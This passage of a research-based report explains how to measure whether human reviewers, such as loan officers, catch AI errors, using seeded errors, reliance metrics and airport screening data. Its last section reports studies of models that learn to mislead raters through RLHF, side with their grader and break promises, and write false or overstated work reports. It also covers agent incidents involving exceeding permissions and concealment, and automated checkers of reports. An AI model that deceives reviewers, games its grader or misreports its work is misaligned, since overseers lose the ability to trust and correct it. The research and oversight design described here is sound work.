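The same approach can show where the threshold ought to be. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) uses the standard result that the best threshold depends on how common errors are and on the ratio of costs. If correct decisions cost nothing, it is:

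best threshold = (share of output that is right ÷ share that is wrong) × (W ÷ M)

The threshold is a ratio, so a value of 2 means that the officer overrides when the evidence is at least twice as likely to appear with a wrong recommendation as with a right one. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and a missed error is four times as bad as a wrongful override, the best threshold is 9 × ¼, or 2.25. Under the bell-curve model, A's officers override at about 2.3 and B's at about 4.9, so A's threshold is almost exactly right under these assumptions.

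If the AI improves until only 1% of its output is wrong, the best threshold rises from 2.25 to about 25. Officers who override less often as the AI improves may be responding sensibly, so a falling catch rate doesn't prove they have become careless. A fall in d′ is better evidence of carelessness, because it means they have become worse at telling right output from wrong.

### Errors the operator would have made anyway

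Suppose officers make a decision, see a wrong recommendation and then decide again. If the final decision is wrong, the AI may have led them away from the right answer, or they may have had the wrong answer from the start. The catch rate treats these cases alike. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate them with two measures:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the operator was wrong at first and the AI was right

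relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the operator was right at first and the AI was wrong

Suppose that in 100 cases where the AI is wrong, officers are right at first in 60 and keep the right answer in 45 of those. Relative self-reliance is 45 ÷ 60, or 75%. If they stick with their wrong answers in the other 40 cases, the catch rate is 45%. A less persuasive display might save some of the 15 right answers they gave up, but it wouldn't help in the other 40 cases, where officers need better evidence or more training.

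Schemmer and colleagues used the measures in an experiment with 200 people who tried to spot fake hotel reviews. When the interface highlighted the words that had influenced the AI, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, while relative self-reliance went from 71.9% to 69.5%. Average trust was almost the same in both groups (4.45 without highlighting and 4.40 with it, out of 7), so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in reliance.

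The researchers argue that people weren't simply following the AI more often, because relative self-reliance did not fall significantly. But the data are compatible with a fall of about ten percentage points, as large as the gain in relative AI reliance, so people may just have become more willing to follow the AI. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found clearer signs of this shift. Explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance compared with feature scores, and lowered relative self-reliance compared with no explanation.

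Both measures require the operator to answer before seeing the AI's output. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed, but many products show the AI's answer immediately. Asking for a first answer is a form of cognitive forcing, so a test that does this may make the product look better than it is. The measures also don't suit permission prompts, since a programmer reviewing an agent's command usually hasn't written their own first.

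### Following the AI too often or in the wrong cases

Operators can lose accuracy because they follow the AI too often or too rarely, or because they follow it in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, measures each loss. It defines reliance as the share of disagreements in which the operator follows the AI.

The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever does better alone. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who uses all the available information to pick the better answer in each disagreement. The difference between these scores is the most that combining the AI and the person could add. Guo and colleagues then calculate the ideal decision-maker's score if it had to side with the AI exactly as often as the real operators do.

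reliance loss = (benchmark − ideal score at the operators' reliance) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

discrimination loss = (ideal score at the operators' reliance − actual score) ÷ (benchmark − baseline)

The earlier example with confidence scores illustrates this. In the version where officers did better than the AI on doubtful cases, officers disagreed with the AI 75 times on confident cases and 200 times on doubtful ones. With the scores on screen, they switched to the AI's answer 45 times on confident cases and 40 times on doubtful ones.

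| | Right decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| AI alone | 750 |
| Officers alone (baseline) | 775 |
| Officers who see the AI's answer and score | 780 |
| Ideal choice of 85 switches | 797.5 |
| Ideal choice with any number of switches (benchmark) | 800 |

The ideal is to switch in all 75 disagreements on confident cases and in none on doubtful ones. Someone who had to make 85 switches would add ten doubtful cases, losing 2.5 right decisions on average. The reliance loss is therefore 2.5 ÷ 25, or 10% of the possible gain, and the discrimination loss is 17.5 ÷ 25, or 70%. The officers achieved the remaining 20%. Telling them to trust the AI a little less would hardly help, because they lose most of the gain by switching in the wrong cases.

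Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalyzed the law school admission questions from Bansal and colleagues' experiment. People followed the AI too often, but this hurt their performance only slightly, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. In other researchers' experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than people that even ideal choices barely improved on it, so the experiment was a weak test of whether people and AI do better together.

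The benchmark can be too high. When every case is a different text, the calculation assumes an ideal reader could have foreseen each outcome, which exaggerates the discrimination loss. Guo and colleagues repeated the analysis with similar cases grouped and reached the same conclusions.

### A test protocol

A bank could compare two interfaces as follows.

1. Before the test, write down what counts as an error and what counts as catching it. Collect real errors from past files.
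2. Measure how officers do without the AI and how the AI does without officers. The AI's score is also what officers would get by accepting everything, which Recchia and colleagues' freelancers failed to beat.
3. Assign officers to the interfaces at random and give both groups the same mix of cases.
4. Keep errors about as rare as they are in ordinary work.
5. Add seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed in the officers' work to see whether they catch them. Anthropic's swapped command in a permission prompt was one.
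6. Report the catch rate and the wrongful-override rate separately, with the number of cases behind each, and then calculate d′ and the costs.
7. Record whether each override fixed the problem, and whether it came in time.
8. Repeat the test after several weeks of normal use.

The AI's error rate matters because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial baggage-screening task in which the miss rate rose fourfold when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people who see few targets become less willing to report one, so they catch fewer targets but also raise fewer false alarms. Half of the AI's advice in Schemmer and colleagues' experiment was wrong. Such a test may greatly overestimate how often people would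 catch the mistakes of an AI that errs once in 100 cases.

An override can also fail to prevent the harm. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides oversight into monitoring, which means noticing a problem, and intervention, which requires the opportunity and the means to do something about it. A bank could measure the result of both:

errors prevented = catch rate × share caught in time × share where the override worked

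Suppose officers catch half of an agent's wrong payments. If they catch 80% of those before the money leaves, and the stop button works in 75% of those cases, they prevent 30% of the wrong payments. A better explanation might raise the catch rate, but a ten-minute delay before each payment might prevent more wrong payments.

Results from the first day may not last. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people who saw recommendations lowered their thresholds between the first ten puzzles and the next ten. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have rarely studied how reliance develops over time. Twenty of the 22 experiments in their review used novices, but a bank can test the officers who will use the interface.

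### How many seeded errors a test needs

A catch rate from a few errors is very uncertain. The usual 95% margin, for a catch rate c and n independent seeded errors, is:

margin = 1.96 × √(c × (1 − c) ÷ n)

If operators catch 25 of 50 seeded errors, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points, so the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%.

| Seeded errors | Margin at a 50% catch rate |
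|---|---|
| 50 | ±13.9 points |
| 200 | ±6.9 points |
| 400 | ±4.9 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points |

Comparing two interfaces takes more data, because both catch rates are uncertain. With 50 seeded errors for each, the margin on the difference between A and B would be about 19 points. The test would probably detect their 23-point gap, but it could easily miss a 10-point gap. The wrongful-override rate is easier to measure because correct output is common. With 900 correct recommendations and a rate of 10%, the margin is two points.

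An officer who handles 40 applications a day, 2% of them seeded, would need about three months to see 50 seeded errors. Ten officers would together see 50 in a little over six working days. The bank can therefore learn about an interface much faster than about any one officer, although the real margin of error will be wider if some officers are much better than others.

### Projected threats at airport security

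Many airports already use seeded errors every day. A system called threat image projection adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it. If not, staff inspect the bag.

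The best evidence comes from Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. They analyzed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. One question was how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. Reliability is the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in performance instead of luck. When a test becomes k times as long, its reliability r changes as follows:

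new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

In the first half-year, 93 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. Twice as many would give about 0.82. When a score has consequences for the person, experts recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9. Reaching 0.9 took 357 projections in the first half-year and would have taken 728 in the last, more than any screener saw. By then, screeners were catching more than 90% of the projections, so their scores were too close together to tell the screeners apart. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average detection rate approaches 90%.

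The study also compared the scores with results from 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security in their bags. Screeners found 79% of these items. Each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on projections was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item. This result is useful support because an earlier, much smaller study found a moderate correlation in one dataset and none in another.

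Screeners caught a larger share of the projections than of the real items. A score of 90% on projections therefore doesn't mean a screener finds 90% of real threats, but the scores can still help compare screeners or periods. A bank should treat its catch rate on seeded errors with similar caution.

The airport system recorded hits and misses but no usable false-alarm rate, because screeners also reject bags for ordinary reasons such as large bottles of liquid. So the researchers couldn't calculate d′, and a screener who flagged every bag would have had a perfect score. A bank can avoid this problem by checking whether the recommendations its officers overrode were correct.

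In a US aviation test plan, Maguire and Dunn asked whether projection measures screeners' performance and whether it also improves it. Buser and colleagues' data mainly address the first question. Catch rates rose over the four years, but that may be because screeners gained experience or came to recognize the images.

### Objections to seeded errors

Seeded errors may make operators more alert. If an AI makes ten errors in 1,000 cases and the bank adds 20 more, officers face three times as many errors. They may become quicker to suspect an error and catch a larger share of them, so the test would overstate how well they do when no errors are added.

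The bank can check whether seeding changes officers' behavior by giving some officers one seeded error in 1,000 cases and others 20. A much higher catch rate with 20 would show that it does. The comparison between two interfaces is less affected, because officers using either one see the same number of seeded errors. The bank could also keep seeding errors permanently, which would make the extra alertness part of the normal review. But more alert officers may not be better at telling errors from correct cases. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* concluded that inserting extra test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

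Bainbridge warned that operators would trust a computer less if it were made to fail more often. Immediate feedback reduces this problem by telling officers that the mistake was a test, not the AI's own. However, Buser and colleagues note that screeners may wrongly assume a bag is safe once the system shows that it contains no projection.

Seeded errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) studied this with 83 screeners and 600 projected images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made threats easier to find, but the researchers estimate that without it the overall miss rate would have risen only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

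Errors seeded in an AI's reasoning have no such visible seams, but they can still differ from real ones. A bank that seeds only double-counted salaries won't learn how officers handle forged payslips. The choice of errors can largely determine the result, as it did with Dissanayake and colleagues' silent defects. The bank should take its seeded errors from real failures, report the catch rate for each type, and recheck a random sample of accepted cases for types of error it did not anticipate.

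If seeded errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, they can also show how many real errors officers miss:

real errors missed = real errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

Suppose officers caught 40 real errors last quarter and 25 of the 50 seeded ones. They probably missed about 40 real errors too, though with so few seeded errors, the number missed could be anywhere from about 23 to 71. If the random sample of accepted cases points to far more missed errors than that, the seeded errors were too easy to catch.

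### What Article 14 requires

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) observes that laws often require effective human oversight, although research on whether oversight works is mixed. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires such oversight for "high-risk" systems, including most that assess a person's creditworthiness. Companies must design these systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

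Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely automatically or too much on the system's output. An on-screen warning might make loan officers aware of this tendency without helping them catch more errors.

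Article 14 of the Act was originally due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to no later than December 2, 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and no later than August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The date that applies to a bank depends on whether the postponement is in force.

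Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate and does not require companies to measure their catch rate. The Act leaves much of the technical detail to European standards, and delays in writing them were one reason for the proposed postponement. Those standards could include a seeded-error test, and a bank could use one now as evidence that its oversight is effective. The EU already goes further in aviation. According to Buser and colleagues, screeners who detect too few projected threats must take additional training.

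## Whether a capable AI could shape the interface to reduce scrutiny

In the bank's tests, people designed the interface and the AI supplied the recommendations. But AI agents now write summaries of their own actions for operators, and language models write code for web pages and apps. An operator may therefore check an AI's work using text, and sometimes a whole screen, that an AI produced.

An interface could come to discourage scrutiny in three ways. Designers might try several versions and keep the one users approve of most. Developers might train a model on people's ratings, so that it learns to write whatever people rate highly. Or a model might have an aim that operators would block if they knew about it, and present its work so that they don't find out. The first two could happen without anyone intending to reduce scrutiny, while in the third the model would be trying to avoid it.

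### Why choosing by approval favors persuasion

Suppose the bank wants a better summary at the top of each loan recommendation. It has a language model write several versions, shows each to some of its officers and keeps the version whose recommendations they approve most often. Choosing the summary this way can reduce scrutiny.

1. The versions differ in how readily officers accept a recommendation, and in how well officers can tell right ones from wrong ones.
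2. An officer who misses an error approves the recommendation, exactly as if it were correct. An officer who catches the error doesn't.
3. All else being equal, the approval rate therefore rises when officers miss more errors.
4. By keeping the version with the most approvals, the bank tends to keep one that makes officers more accepting, whether or not it helps them find errors.
5. If the bank then tests new variations on the winner, the effect can build up over several rounds.

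The formula for approval is the same as the earlier one for accuracy, p × a + (1 − p) × c, except that it counts the errors officers miss instead of the ones they catch:

approval = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − c)

Each additional error officers catch raises accuracy and lowers approval by the same amount. Approval reaches 100% only when officers accept everything and therefore catch no errors.

The invented figures for interface A, interface B and A with payslips can serve as three versions of the summary.

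| Per 1,000 cases | Correct output approved | Errors approved | Approval | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures only (A) | 810 | 50 | 86.0% | 50% |
| Figures beside the payslips | 810 | 30 | 84.0% | 70% |
| Fluent reasons (B) | 873 | 73 | 94.6% | 27% |

The version with the highest approval has the lowest catch rate, and the one with the lowest approval has the highest. The bank couldn't detect a falling catch rate from accuracy either, because accuracy is 90% with the fluent reasons and would still be 90% if later rounds led officers to accept everything. The bank can measure approval from every click, but it can't calculate a catch rate until someone finds out which recommendations were wrong.

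Higher approval can reflect better decisions. A summary that helps officers recognize correct recommendations raises approval by reducing wrongful overrides. Ratings are also more informative when errors come to light quickly. A programmer whose new code crashes within the hour can give it a bad rating, but a loan officer may not learn of a mistake for years.

People sometimes prefer the display that serves them worse. In the experiment on plates of food, those making real decisions preferred one explanation even though they caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. People may not complain about the problem either. *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that mild manipulation in an interface can change what people do without provoking a backlash. It argues that language models make this manipulation harder to notice because the influence comes from tone, agreement and confident advice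 instead of buttons and menus.

### Interfaces that models write

When a model writes the interface, manipulative features can appear even if nobody asks for them. In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four language models generate 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels, shopping carts and membership pages. Four interaction designers looked for deceptive designs, which steer users toward choices that benefit the company at the users' expense. They found at least one in 55.8% of the parts and two or more in 30.6%. Many used color to influence choices or hid essential information. One shopping cart gave customers no way to remove an item.

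A third of the requests included an instruction to pursue business goals such as higher sales, another third included one to follow principles of good design for users, and the rest had neither. Compared with no instruction, business goals raised the share of parts with a deceptive design by 15.8 percentage points, and the user principles lowered it by 5.8. Given the overall average, the shares must have been about 68% with business goals, 52% with no instruction and 47% with user principles. In a second study of 216 parts, an instruction based on human values worked better than one to avoid deceptive designs.

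Models may have learned to include these features from existing shops, where designers have long kept whatever increases sales. The study counted the features but did not measure how shoppers responded to them, and it did not examine the screens on which people review an AI's work. On a review screen, the equivalent might be a large green "approve" button beside a small gray link for rejecting. The results are a reason to check model-written review screens for such features, but they don't show how common the features are on those screens.

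### Training on people's ratings

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If raters can't tell some wrong answers from right ones, this training can reward answers for looking right.

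Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. The researchers based the first model's reward on two sources, people's judgments of similar arguments and general chatbot ratings. They rewarded the second for passing two very simple tests, because people who reviewed such code mostly tried simple tests. Then 45 people judged answers from before and after training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

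| | Change in approval | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Stories, general chatbot ratings | +9.4 points | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Training barely increased how often the models' answers were correct. People spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds against 540), so the fall in the catch rate wasn't due to less effort. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for actually being correct, it misled people far less often and became more accurate.

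The size of these effects is now in doubt, after Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code (*Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*). During training, the model saw only the first 482 tokens (words or pieces of words) of stories that averaged about 5,000, so it usually couldn't have worked out the answer. The model that predicted the ratings didn't see the story at all, so it could reward an argument only for how it sounded.

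Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with a newer model that saw the full story and reasoned before it answered. This time accuracy rose with the reward. When they removed most of the story again, accuracy dropped sharply but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text may therefore explain only part of the original result. They didn't repeat the tests with people, so it is unclear whether the remaining errors had become more convincing.

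Wen and colleagues replied that truncated text is common in training, and that they withheld the story to imitate raters who have no time to check a long document. Their figures are probably a poor guide to the effects of ordinary RLHF. They are more relevant to a bank whose officers rate summaries without opening the applicant's file, because those officers, like the raters in the study, can't reward a summary for matching its source. Chandna and colleagues accept the general concern, and say that training on user feedback has led to misleading behavior in real products.

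### When one adviser becomes more persuasive

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested selection by approval more directly. An AI adviser read a science-fiction story and argued for one of two answers to a question about it. The judge could question the adviser and see verified quotations, but could not read the story. The researchers assigned the adviser the wrong answer half the time.

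To make the adviser more persuasive, Khan and colleagues had it write up to 16 versions of each argument, and another model picked the one most likely to convince the judge. As they strengthened this selection, the adviser's persuasiveness grew more when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one, and the judge's accuracy fell. They suggest this is because models trained to be honest start out worse at arguing for wrong answers and so have more room to improve at it.

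The judge in this part of the study was GPT-4-Turbo, so the decline may not be the same for people. Human judges were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and possible answers, 78% with one-sided advice from a persuasive model, and 88% when two advisers argued for opposite answers. With two advisers, greater persuasiveness raised the AI judge's accuracy.

In later experiments, people also judged better with opposing advisers than with a single one, though the size of the benefit varied. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found this for both human and AI judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they heard the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate. After one-sided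 advice, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

Even after the debate, people did only slightly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that fall was not statistically significant. Debate between AIs may therefore help a human operator without giving an automated reviewer the same benefit.

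### Models that side with their grader

Reinforcement learning can also lead a model to act on what it believes its grader favors. The grader is the person or program that scores the model's output. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. The versions came from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, so they were not the released model.

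The researchers made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Each copy then had to choose between finishing a programming task and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor.

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
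|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the later version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In a separate test, Højmark and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, with versions of it that others had trained to cheat for higher scores. On average, behavior shifted toward the grader's supposed preferences by 33 points in the original model and 86 in the versions trained to cheat.

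If a model like this is rewarded for operators' approval, it might write summaries to win approval even when the operator needs to hear bad news. This is an inference, because the experiments tested promises and coding choices and did not measure whether people caught fewer errors. They do show that a model can behave honestly because it expects honesty to score well. Such a model may behave differently if it thinks the scoring has changed.

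### Agents' reports on their own work

When an agent finishes a long task, the operator often reads only its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' reports with their logs in several thousand real programming sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, reports referred to about 9% of the actions. A short report has to leave out most actions, so this figure doesn't show that the reports omitted anything important.

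An agent's report tended to match the log when the agent followed its plan, but the further the agent departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead of what it had done. An operator who compared the report with the plan could then be reassured by the match, even though the agent had done something else. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say they can't tell from their data why this happens, and they don't attribute it to intent.

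Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from the same collection of sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In one case, an agent reported that its fix was live and working, but the successful health check was for the previous version.

Of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user challenged them, 69% overstated what the agent had achieved. The share among all false claims may be lower, because users have more reason to challenge a false claim of success than a false claim of failure. The reports alone don't show whether an agent overstated its success because it made a mistake, because training rewarded confident reports, or because it was trying to mislead the user.

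An accurate report can also leave out what the operator needs. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (2026), Xu, Zhang and colleagues wrote 4,799 questions about what happened during 37 programming tasks, then had language models answer them from different records.

| What the reader saw | Score |
|---|---|
| The user's instructions and the agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
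| The full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7% |

The agents scored 93.6% when the researchers asked them directly, so the information was available, but an operator would have had to know what to ask. In one task, an agent found that a password change could cause a server error for some users but did not explain this in its reports. Even after 30 successful repairs, readers of the reports scored 34.8 points lower than readers of the full record.

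Most of the missing information was detail about things the reports did mention. Briefly mentioning an event did not improve readers' answers, but adding evidence about it raised their scores by 18.9 points over the mention alone. The researchers could see the correct answers when they chose that evidence, so an ordinary summary would probably help less. The readers were also models, and people might remember less of a long record or notice different things.

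### Deliberate attempts to avoid scrutiny

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a deployed model altering its operators' review interface to avoid scrutiny. Models have deceived users in other ways, however. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the AI evaluation organization METR, describes 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions. In 25, the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do and took steps to avoid detection or conceal its actions. In five, its steps could have fooled the user even on closer review.

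None of the 44 agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. But the list can include only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and METR says it can't rule out much more severe ones. The list also doesn't measure how often agents deceive people, because METR chose cases that seemed interesting, and 18 of them came from its own tests.

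Ordinary users have reported similar behavior. According to the news site Common Dreams, researchers collected nearly 700 incidents posted online between October 2025 and March 2026, including cases of agents pretending to have finished tasks. A user who posts such a case can usually show that the agent's report was false, but has less evidence about why the agent wrote it.

The closest examples of a model changing what reviewers see come from simulations. Anthropic reports experiments in which agents covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts in ways that would affect later decisions. It says these are not real-world incidents but treats them as early warning signs. Højmark and colleagues cite a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos in which the model changed its answer because of how it might look to someone checking. These cases suggest that some models can take a reviewer's likely reaction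 into account, but not that deployed models do so regularly.

### Designers, logs and other models as checks

A skeptic could reply that companies still control their interfaces. An agent usually can't move the approval button or delete the company's logs, and a second model can check the agent's reports.

Many agents also seem to report their work honestly, at least on short tasks. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) describes tests of 14 combinations of models and coding tools on small programming jobs. In 12 runs, most combinations never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. But 12 runs can't rule out a fairly common problem, since an agent that did this 22% of the time would still have about a one-in-20 chance of never doing it in that many runs.

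*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of their code changes generally fit the code, averaging 0.94 on one automatic measure of similarity in meaning, compared with 0.93 for people's descriptions. Such a measure can show that a description is about the right code, but it may miss a false statement that all the tests passed.

A company that controls the layout controls only part of what operators see. The agent may write the plan, the summary and the explanation of each action, and these can influence an operator even if the buttons stay the same. A company that chooses its layout based on approval may make the problem worse.

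Raw logs are a stronger safeguard because the agent doesn't write them, but they are long. In Xu and colleagues' study, the full terminal display averaged about 25,500 characters, nearly four times the length of the instructions and reports. The display closed about half of the gap between those reports and the full record. Developers often skim logs or look mainly at the final result, so a complete log doesn't ensure that anyone will find an error.

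The evidence for automated checking is better. Yang and colleagues built a checker with GPT-6 Astra that checks each claim in a report against the agent's log, guided by the types of false claims they had found. They compared it with the same model simply asked to look for false claims.

| | Specialized checker | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
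| Sound claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |

The checker was better on both measures, so it didn't catch more false or unsupported claims simply by flagging more claims overall. The published rates imply that about 484 of the 2,356 test claims were false or unsupported, and that the checker missed about 63 of these and flagged about 42 sound ones. The test excluded claims that the records couldn't settle, which may be the hardest to check in practice.

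An automated checker can also be too lenient. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model judge whether agents' logs supported the claims in their reports, and then checked 99 of its judgments by hand. The model had accepted 66 of the claims, but they accepted only 36. They drew this sample from claims that simple matching rules couldn't settle, so it doesn't show how often agents' claims are false. But a company relying on this checker would have thought its agents' reports were much better supported than they were.

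### Keeping the interface useful for oversight

The company can have a separate system write the summary, preferably one that its developers don't reward for the agent's success or the operator's approval. That system is less likely to share the agent's reasons for presenting the work favorably. It needs access to the original records, because if it sees only the agent's report, it can repeat a false claim in more neutral language. Even with full access, a short summary leaves things out. When Xu and colleagues had reports rewritten from the full record at the same length, readers' scores rose by only about eight points.

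Operators also need a quick way to find the evidence for a claim. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend presenting the plan, the log and the report as separate records, and showing which planned steps the agent carried out and which actions weren't in the plan. They also suggest marking any claim of success that has no corresponding check in the log. If the agent reported that all the tests passed but never ran them, the operator would see this without reading the whole log.

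The company should then choose among summaries and layouts by catch rate, with a limit on wrongful overrides. If the bank allowed officers to override at most 10% of correct recommendations, it would choose to show the figures beside the payslips, the layout officers rated lowest. It could still use officers' ratings to find text that is confusing or slow to read.

Testing with seeded errors works only if the system that writes the summaries can't tell which errors are seeded. Its developers also shouldn't train it on the errors they use for testing. Otherwise it could learn to make those errors obvious, and the measured catch rate would rise while officers missed as many real errors as before.
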